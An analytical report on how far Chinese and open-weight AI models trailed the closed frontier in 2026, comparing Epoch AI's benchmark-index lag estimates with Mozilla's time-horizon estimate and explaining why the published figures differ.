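# How many months Chinese and open-weight AI models lag the frontier: the estimates of late 2026

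## What a lag in months measures, and which models are compared

The most capable AI language models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the models on their own servers and sell access to them. A second group of developers is some months behind. Its leading members are mostly Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, and Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai), and most of them publish their best models for anyone to download. People who follow the field usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. The estimates matter politically. Until July 2026, American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, a news report on the launch of Moonshot's model Kimi K3.

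Estimates of the lag in circulation between September and early December 2026 included about three, four, six and nine months, the last a forecast. Estimates vary even within a single source. On 3 December the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the strongest Chinese downloadable model three months behind and the strongest American one six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's work on the subject, lists four months for general ability (May), about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly (September) and six to seven for hacking (October). Nearly all of these estimates can be right at once, because "behind" has more than one meaning and the models on both sides of the comparison vary.

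Most of the estimates rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a rule for marking the answers, so models released a year apart can be compared on one scale. An index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Open-weight models are named after their weights, or parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters "anyone can download, run, and modify", and a closed model as one whose parameters stay private and which users reach through an interface that the developer controls. In practice, not everyone has the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters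 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), too many to fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

### Lag and score gap

Call the best-scoring publicly released model on any date the frontier, and the model that trails it the follower. Two distances separate them:

*lag = today − the last date on which the frontier scored no higher than the follower*

*score gap = the frontier's score today − the follower's score today*

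On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the lag is a horizontal distance and the score gap is a vertical one. Epoch AI computes both and allows for statistical error in the lag.

An invented example shows how much the two differ. An American lab releases model A on 1 January with a score of 100, model B on 1 April with 110 and model C on 1 July with 120. A Chinese lab releases model X on 1 June with 105 and model Y on 1 September with 112.

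| Date | What happens | Frontier | Follower | Lag (days) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | X comes out | 110 | 105 | 62 | 5 |
| 30 June | nothing | 110 | 105 | 91 | 5 |
| 1 July | C replaces B | 120 | 105 | 92 | 15 |
| 31 August | nothing | 120 | 105 | 153 | 15 |
| 1 September | Y replaces X | 120 | 112 | 63 | 8 |

When X appears with 105 points, the lag is 62 days, because the frontier was last at or below that level on 31 March, the final day of A's lead. No models are released for the rest of June, and the lag still grows by one day each day. When C arrives, the score gap triples, but the lag goes from 91 days to 92, as it would have without C, because the lag depends on when the frontier passed 105, and B did that in April.

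Only a better follower can reduce the lag, but some don't improve enough to do so. Y beats B, so the reference date moves forward to 30 June and the lag falls from 153 days to 63. If Y had scored 109, one point below B, the score gap would have shrunk to 11, but the lag would have kept rising, to 154 days.

The lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern over a year. It drops when a big Chinese release comes out, and measuring the same models three months later gives a figure three months larger if no better follower has appeared. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on an index built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Raschka reports, the lag was 93 days, though Kimi had not changed. Kimi also trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 31 points that day, 337 to 368, but the 93 days are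 counted from when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level.

A chart from June 2026 shows the same difference between the lag and the score gap with other models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, but the lag would still be 3.4 months if it had scored 80 or never been released. Within days of its release, Fable 5 ran into an export restriction that Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called an "effective banning", so one could argue over whether it belonged to the public frontier. Leaving it out would change the score gap considerably but not the lag.

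Raschka and yaroslavvb both count from the first day on which a closed model reached the follower's score, whereas the definition above counts from the last day on which the frontier had not yet exceeded it. When the frontier jumps past the follower's score, as B jumped past 105, the two days are adjacent and the choice makes no difference. The choice does matter when scores tie exactly. If X had scored 110, the same as B, the definition above would give a lag of zero on 1 June, since the frontier was no better than X that day, while counting from the first match would give 61 days. Indices that round to whole points produce ties fairly often, so this could explain part of the disagreement between published figures.

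### Three comparisons under one headline

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is different from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, but writers switch between them because the same model usually determines both. Axios' headline on Kimi K3, for example, named two countries, while much of the article's case for why the model mattered was that companies and governments would be able to run it on their own systems.

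The reason is that the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly do not. Chinese models offered only as a service have seldom changed the result. In the scores Epoch AI published in late May, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's interface, had 149.1 points, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had 151.6. Qwen 3.6 Plus was therefore neither the best Chinese model nor the best open one.

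The lags of Chinese and open-weight models can differ for short periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's paying users on 23 October, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) described it as "not yet open weights". The weights were promised by 4 November, so for those twelve days it was a Chinese model but not an open one. By a rough calculation from Raschka's dates, using the same index and method for both lags, the best Chinese model on 23 October was under two months (52 days) behind the closed frontier. The best open model was probably still Kimi K3, whose level closed models had first reached on 23 April. That put it about six months behind (183 days, or somewhat fewer if Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher on that index).

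The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag can also differ because some open-weight models are not Chinese. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the French company Mistral has long released open weights. Until late 2026 the American models made little difference to the open frontier. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, five points below an open Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. Amazon Ergo, announced on 1 December, is a stronger competitor. Amazon (2026) ranked it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reported, and first or second among all the open-weight models in the comparison. Amazon ran many of those tests itself, but Ergo is also the leading American model on Raschka's index, which Amazon did not build, with 323 points against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. If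 Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, models like Ergo would determine the open-weight lag, and it would no longer measure how far behind Chinese models are.

In the comparison between Chinese and American open-weight models, the best Chinese model is the frontier and the best American one follows. Raschka puts the two about three months apart by subtracting Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the closed frontier (93 days) from Ergo's (177 days). But a difference between two lags is not itself a lag, and applying the definition directly probably gives a much smaller number. Kimi K3 matched a level that closed models reached on 23 April, and closed models did not reach Ergo's level until Claude Fable 5 in June, so Kimi K3 must have scored below Ergo. GLM-5.3 probably did too, since its developer's figures showed it tied with Kimi K3 on a related index in August, as the Chinese technology site IT之家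 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese open-weight model to pass Ergo's level, and its weights had been public for 29 days on 3 December. American open-weight models were then about one month behind Chinese ones by the direct definition, or about three by subtracting the lags, and both calculations are reasonable.

### The models and their dates

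An open-weight model's release date can mean either the day the developer first lets customers use it or the day the weights become available for download. The two dates now routinely differ. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted a countdown on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). The weights followed on 27 July, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, and 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) reported four days later that the weights were online.

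Zhipu announced on 14 August that it would finish a safety evaluation and harden GLM-5.3 before publishing it, according to IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), and published it two weeks later, on the evening of 28 August. The licence was tighter this time, requiring institutions with more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The model is still open-weight as those who measure lags use the term.

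Waiting for the weights adds between four and fourteen days to the lag of these four Chinese models if the lag is measured at release. It doesn't change the lag measured as of some later day, which depends only on the follower's score and the frontier's history.

| Model | Developer | Country | Openness | First available (2026) | Weights published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | closed | 23 April | – |
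| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | open-weight | 24 April | 24 April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 9 June | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | China | open-weight | 13 June | 17 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | open-weight | 16 July | 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | China | open-weight | 14 August | 28 August |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | US | closed | 1 September | – |
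| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | open-weight | 23 October | 4 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | closed | November | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | closed | mid-November | – |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | US | open-weight | 1 December | 1 December |

The dates for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 were calculated by counting back Raschka's 177 and 93 days from 3 December. The time between two models' release dates in the table is not the lag between them. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a day apart, but the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's model to be about eight months behind, because the American models it resembled were much older than GPT-5.5.

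## Combined benchmark scores: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the average lag: about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and seven months in a separate study of Chinese and American models. All three use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the choice of benchmarks explains little of the difference. Most of it probably comes from differences in how Epoch decided when a lagging model had caught up.

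### One score from 41 benchmarks

A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score close to 100%, and a test hard enough to separate them is too hard for the models of three years ago. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. Google's own models are in the ranking, though Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

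The core is a formula from Item Response Theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it in this form:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

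| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula can also estimate a model's ECI from its benchmark scores. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of about 150, and a score of 39% on WeirdML implies about 140. Suppose one model gets both scores, and that results on each benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points. A difference of that size changes the implied ECI by about 5 points on WeirdML but only about 2 on ARC-AGI. The combined estimate is therefore 148 or 149, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure.

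The difficulties and slopes are also unknown in advance, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities by finding values that fit all the results at once. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a benchmark, Epoch's method rates it as difficult and gives more credit to a model that does well on it. Epoch uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so newer or American models get no built-in advantage.

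The resulting scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. A score means nothing on its own, but Epoch AI intends a 10-point difference to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

Scores are uncertain partly because benchmark results are noisy and some models have few of them. Epoch includes a model in the index once it has four results between 10% and 90%. In its data of 1 September 2026, for instance, Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 143.8 points, with a 90% chance that the true value lay between 140.5 and 157.8. That range is wider than a year of progress at the frontier. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

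Scores can also change long after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive. Between late May and 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 154.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the frontier model for two weeks in February and March under the May scores, but at no point under the September scores.

### The May 2026 study: four months or six

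On 29 May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. They went through every day from 1 January to 28 May and did the same thing for each:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. Go back through the history of the frontier to the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
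3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these 148 daily counts.

To apply the "not significantly better" test in step 2, Epoch draws a random sample from its full set of benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out. It refits the index on that sample and records each model's score, then repeats the process many times. Epoch counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples.

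Epoch compares the two models within each sample, which is a stricter test than checking whether their published intervals overlap. In the May data, the intervals for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlap. Much of their width must come from the whole scale stretching or shifting between samples, because even GPT-5, which defines the 150 mark, has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6. When the scale changes this way, both models move together and Kimi is still behind.

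The average lag is four months under the 5% rule (the "lenient rule"). Edwards and Emberson add that it would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher published score, with no allowance for error (the "strict rule"). The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The lenient rule strongly favors the follower, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the data rule that out at the 5% threshold. As a result, noisier scores produce a shorter estimated lag. If Epoch threw away half its benchmark results, the spread of scores would widen, open-weight models would count as level with more recent frontier models, and the estimated lag would fall although no model had changed. Four months is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, though Epoch put it in its headline and others, including Mozilla,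 have since used it. Epoch warns that the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because leading closed labs hold some models back.

### Kimi K2.6 under both rules

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It was the highest-scoring open-weight model for the rest of the study period, with 151.6 points in the May data. (DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days later but had no score yet. Epoch later put it below Kimi.) These are the frontier models nearest to it, with their May scores:

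| Frontier model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |

Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 has caught GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag on release day was 154 days, or five months, counted from 17 November 2025, the last day before the frontier passed Kimi's level with the release of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October, scored only a fraction of a point above GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release would give 256 days, but this would overstate the lag because Kimi is better than GPT-5.

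Under the lenient rule, the result depends on how often Kimi beats Gemini 3 Pro in the resampled scores. Epoch's table gives only a separate interval for each model, but the narrower intervals in the September data allow a rough calculation. In that data, Kimi has 151.0 points and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1. If the errors in the scores are independent, Kimi would beat Gemini 3 Pro in about 8% of samples and GPT-5.2 Pro in fewer than 1%. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the 8% would be lower, so even Gemini 3 Pro is a close call.

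| Newest frontier model that Kimi K2.6 has caught | Frontier stayed at that level until | Lag on 20 April | Lag on 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro (strict rule) | 17 November 2025 | 154 days | 192 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (probably the lenient rule) | 10 December 2025 | 131 days | 169 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (if the samples were noisier) | 4 February 2026 | 75 days | 113 days |

For Kimi K2.6, the choice of rule probably changes the lag by 23 days. It mattered much more for Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released earlier in the spring, on 7 April. GLM-5.1 had 149.94 points in the May data, 0.06 below GPT-5. Under the strict rule it had not caught GPT-5 and was 244 days behind on its release day, but under the lenient rule it had clearly caught both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and was at most 141 days behind. The difference is this large because those two models together held the lead for more than three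 months.

By September, Epoch's refitted index had GLM-5.1 at 150.9 points, above both models, and on those scores the strict rule also gives a lag of 141 days. A revision of less than one point had shortened the lag by more than three months. The strict rule's estimate for any single day can swing by months on differences far smaller than the error in the scores, though it isn't biased towards short lags as the lenient rule is. Averaging over many days and several followers reduces these swings.

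### Converting the score gap into months

The score gap can be used to check the estimated lag without a rule for when one model has caught up with another. In an analysis of data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Dividing the 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months, and the gap's interval of 7 to 11 points gives a range of six to nine months. Both inputs come from Epoch, but the calculation is this report's, and Epoch has not published a seven-month lag for open-weight models.

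This is consistent with Epoch's comparison of the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The trend line gives a lag of seven months, compared with six under the strict rule, partly because the line rises steadily while the actual frontier rises only when a record-setting model comes out. Epoch fits the line to those models' scores on their release dates. Between releases the line moves above the frontier, so it usually reaches a given score first. Thirteen record-setting models came out between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average, so the line should run about half that time, or nearly a month, ahead of the frontier.

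The effect is larger for Kimi K2.6. The trend line reached Kimi K2.6's September score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025, 232 days before the model came out. The actual frontier was well below its long-run trend that autumn and didn't reach that score until Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the strict rule gives a lag of only 154 days.

For the first five months of 2026, the same index therefore puts the lag at about seven months by the trend and six by actual release dates. Epoch's 5% rule, which allows for statistical error, reduces the six months to four.

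The 14-point rate may already be out of date. Claude Fable 5, released in June with 162.5 points, was still the highest-scoring model in the September data, although the trend line had risen to 165 by the end of August. Extended to 3 December, the line reaches 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. If the frontier has moved more slowly than the trend line, each point of score gap corresponds to a longer lag.

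### The October 2025 study and the US–China study

The three-month figure comes from an earlier study by Emberson, which Epoch AI published on 30 October 2025. It compares open-weight models from any country with the frontier between January 2023 and October 2025. Its more exact estimate is 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

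Emberson also used a more lenient rule, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model with 125 points, caught up with GPT-4, which had 126, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. The gap closed completely by the same rule in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, with 128 points, counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130. It reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

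A lag of 3.5 months looks short for an average gap of 7 points, which is 14 months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year and six months at the current rate. The statistical allowance must have shortened the lag even more here than in the May study, as one would expect when the interval on the gap begins at zero. Epoch noted that Emberson's study probably overstates the gap at the end of the period, because there weren't enough results to score some recent open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b.

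The seven-month figure is the mean lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023. In that study, whose newest models date from December 2025, Epoch AI again measured the lag for each day, but counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and is due as much to GPT-4's long lead as to the pace of Chinese progress. Epoch AI later found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. If the frontier has stayed at one level for a year, a follower still below that level will have a long lag even if it is improving fast.

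| Study | Followers | Period | A follower has caught up if | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | the difference is not statistically significant | 3.5 months |
| US–China | Chinese | 2023 to December 2025 | its score is no more than one point lower | 7 months |
| May 2026, lenient rule | open-weight | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | it wins in at least 5% of samples | 4 months |
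| May 2026, strict rule | open-weight | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | its point estimate is higher | 6 months |

The Chinese lag in the US–China study is twice the open-weight lag in the October study, even though the studies cover almost the same period and Epoch notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta's Llama models explain some of the difference, because they shortened the open-weight lag in 2024 but aren't Chinese. The October study also averaged over score levels, while the US–China study averaged over days, and it is hard to tell how much that matters.

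But the rule is probably the largest cause, as the second half of 2025 shows. On 25 July Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 in the US–China data, 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. The rule requires a model to come within one point, and no Chinese model came that close to o3 that year, so by 31 December the Chinese lag was 260 days and still growing. But the 1.5-point difference is well within the error of the two scores. Under a rule based on statistical significance, Qwen3 would have caught o3, and probably also xAI's Grok 4, on the day Qwen3 was released. The lag would then have been counted only from the day before GPT-5's release in August, and would have been 147 days on 31 December.

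An allowance of one point is small by comparison, though it covered more time when progress was slow. At 6 points a year, one point is two months of progress, and at 14 it is less than one month. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. For recent models, the one-point rule often gives the same result as the strict rule. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't match it under either rule.

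Similar rules can therefore be compared across periods. The lenient estimates are 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026, and Epoch described the lag as slightly larger than before. But four months is well inside the October study's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The stricter estimates fell from seven months to six, but the first is for Chinese models and the second for open-weight ones. Neither pair is good evidence that the lag grew or shrank between the two periods. In both periods, the choice between a lenient and a stricter rule changes the estimate by two months or more.

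### No new average since Kimi K3

Epoch AI has not updated any of these averages since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its dated list of work on open-weight models runs to 29 October but includes no study published after May on the general lag. The later estimates cover only hacking, for which Epoch has a separate index, and furniture assembly.

In the September scores, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points, between GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so under the strict rule Kimi K3 was 134 days behind at launch, or a little over four months. The one-point rule gives the same result because GPT-5.4 Pro is more than one point ahead. Under the lenient rule, again assuming independent errors, Kimi K3 has caught up with GPT-5.4 Pro but not with GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, so it was 85 days behind at launch.

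Kimi K2.6 was 154 days behind the frontier at its launch under one rule and probably 131 days behind under the other, so Kimi K3 started closer to the frontier under both. The day before Kimi K3 appeared, the best open-weight model in the index was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was 240 days behind under the strict rule and 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. The open-weight lag kept growing for another eleven days, until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

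This drop in the lag does not by itself mean that Chinese progress sped up. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. By 1 September the strict lag had grown back to 181 days and the lenient lag to 132, because no model in Epoch's data had improved on Kimi K3. The data do not include GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu had published four days earlier.

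## Length of tasks: Mozilla's September 2026 estimate

In mid-September 2026, when Epoch's latest average was more than three months old, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4.4 months. It based the estimate on how long a task can get before a model fails at it half the time, rather than on a combined benchmark score.

The figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a recurring report on what open-weight models can do, what they cost and who uses them. The first edition came out on 14 July, and version 1.1 followed in September with data up to 1 September. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, combined a survey of about 1,400 developers with traffic data and other organisations' benchmark results. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and when it announced the first edition it urged companies to "be owners, not renters" of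 their AI. TIME reported in July that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, had described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A range of three to six months is also attributed to Mozilla, but the only figure traceable to the report is 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware and *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie* (Baba Aissa, 2026) both cite that figure from the report.

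### How METR measures a time horizon

Mozilla fitted its estimate to data from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. METR's unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. The procedure, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
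2. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of 12 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people who know no more about the project than a new hire would, so someone familiar with the code would often need less time.

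The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR (2026) introduced it in January and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

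### From a ratio of task lengths to months

Mozilla's summary gives a lag of about 4.4 months, a ratio of 1.74 between the task lengths of closed and open models, and two doubling times. The horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9. Mozilla's summary does not spell out how these numbers are connected, but one formula fits them:

*lag = closed doubling time × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)*

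The logarithm converts the ratio into a number of doublings. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so it took 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months to grow by a factor of 1.74.

Mozilla describes 1.74 as the ratio that the lag implies, so it probably calculated the ratio from the lag. If so, the ratio isn't separate evidence for the lag. It does indicate which doubling time Mozilla used, because a lag of 4.4 months would have implied a ratio of 2.2 with the doubling time for open models.

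Multiplying 0.8 by the open doubling time of 3.9 months gives 3.1 months, which is a forecast of how long open models would need to reach the level closed models have today if they kept improving at that pace. The lag is how long ago closed models were at the level open models have today, so 4.4 months is the right answer to the question Mozilla asked, and the one comparable with Epoch's figures.

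A ratio of 1.74 makes less difference to a user than it might seem. METR's data put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model that Mozilla cites, at about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) at about 70 minutes. Its chance of success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer. The table compares the success curve determined by those two points with that of an imaginary open model whose horizon is 1.74 times shorter and whose success rate falls equally slowly. Neither METR nor Mozilla published the percentages in the table.

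| Task length for a human expert | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open model with a horizon of 6.9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 76% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 48% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 42% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 32% |

The two models' success rates never differ by more than about eight percentage points. Mozilla describes a much sharper difference: "Under eight hours either model does the job; past twelve, neither does." But by METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 fails at a fifth of tasks that take a person little more than an hour, and its success rate doesn't drop sharply at eight or twelve hours. The range from eight to twelve hours also doesn't quite match Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months. Twelve hours is 1.5 times eight, an increase that takes 3.2 months at Mozilla's doubling time for closed models.

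### Where the two trends would cross

If open models really do double their horizon faster than closed ones, they will eventually overtake them. Open models gain 1 ÷ 3.9 = 0.256 doublings a month and closed models 1 ÷ 5.5 = 0.182, so the gap shrinks by about 0.075 doublings a month. At that rate, the gap of 0.8 doublings on 1 September 2026 would close in 10.7 months, in late July 2027. This date is extrapolated from Mozilla's numbers and is not Mozilla's own forecast.

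There are good reasons not to believe it. One is that the same two lines, extended backwards, imply that open models were 9.3 months behind in September 2025 and 14 months behind in September 2024. Epoch's index shows no such decline, and its comparable estimates for 2023 to 2025 and for early 2026 are within about a month of each other. Horizons could have behaved differently from general scores, but a lag that fell by ten months in two years should have at least partly shown up in the index.

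The crossing date also depends heavily on the doubling time for closed models, and Mozilla's estimate of it is longer than METR's. Metavert, which read METR's data file in October, gives METR's estimate for the frontier since 2023 as 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Mozilla's 5.5 months, about 167 days, lies outside that interval. Mozilla may have used data from further back, or included closed models that were never at the frontier. Either choice could lengthen the doubling time. For the longer period from 2019 through 2025, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the pace at a little under two doublings a year, or more than six months per doubling.

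The next table changes only the doubling time for closed models, keeping Mozilla's ratio and its doubling time for open models. A new fit would also change the ratio, so the table shows how sensitive the results are to the closed models' doubling time and doesn't offer better estimates.

| Closed doubling time | Lag at a ratio of 1.74 | Time until open models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 11 months |
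| 5.2 months (slow end of METR's interval) | 4.1 months | 12 to 13 months |
| 4.2 months (METR's estimate) | 3.4 months | more than 3 years |
| 3.4 months (fast end of METR's interval) | 2.7 months | never |

The lag changes by less than two months over this range, but the lines could cross next summer or never. They are nearly parallel, so a small change in either slope moves the crossing a long way.

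The open trend has a weakness of its own. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks turned out to be hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. A model that improves steadily will seem to race through the easy stretch and then slow down. Metavert puts the closed frontier at 15 to 30 minutes in late 2024, so the open models of that winter were probably still inside it. If Mozilla's open trend starts there, part of the 3.9-month doubling time comes from the scale, and it would be a mistake to expect the same speed at seven or twelve hours. (Outside the easy stretch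 Fithian found the relationship close to linear, so a ratio of 1.74 means about the same at one hour as at ten.)

### The measurements behind the fit

Mozilla calls its computation a "simplified reproduction" and had little recent METR data on open-weight models to work with. METR's log of additions lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and, in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. When Mozilla closed its data on 1 September, METR had published no horizon for any later open-weight model, including Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Some of the older models may also lack comparable figures, because METR re-estimated only 14 models when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1 and had logged more than 14 in 2025 alone.

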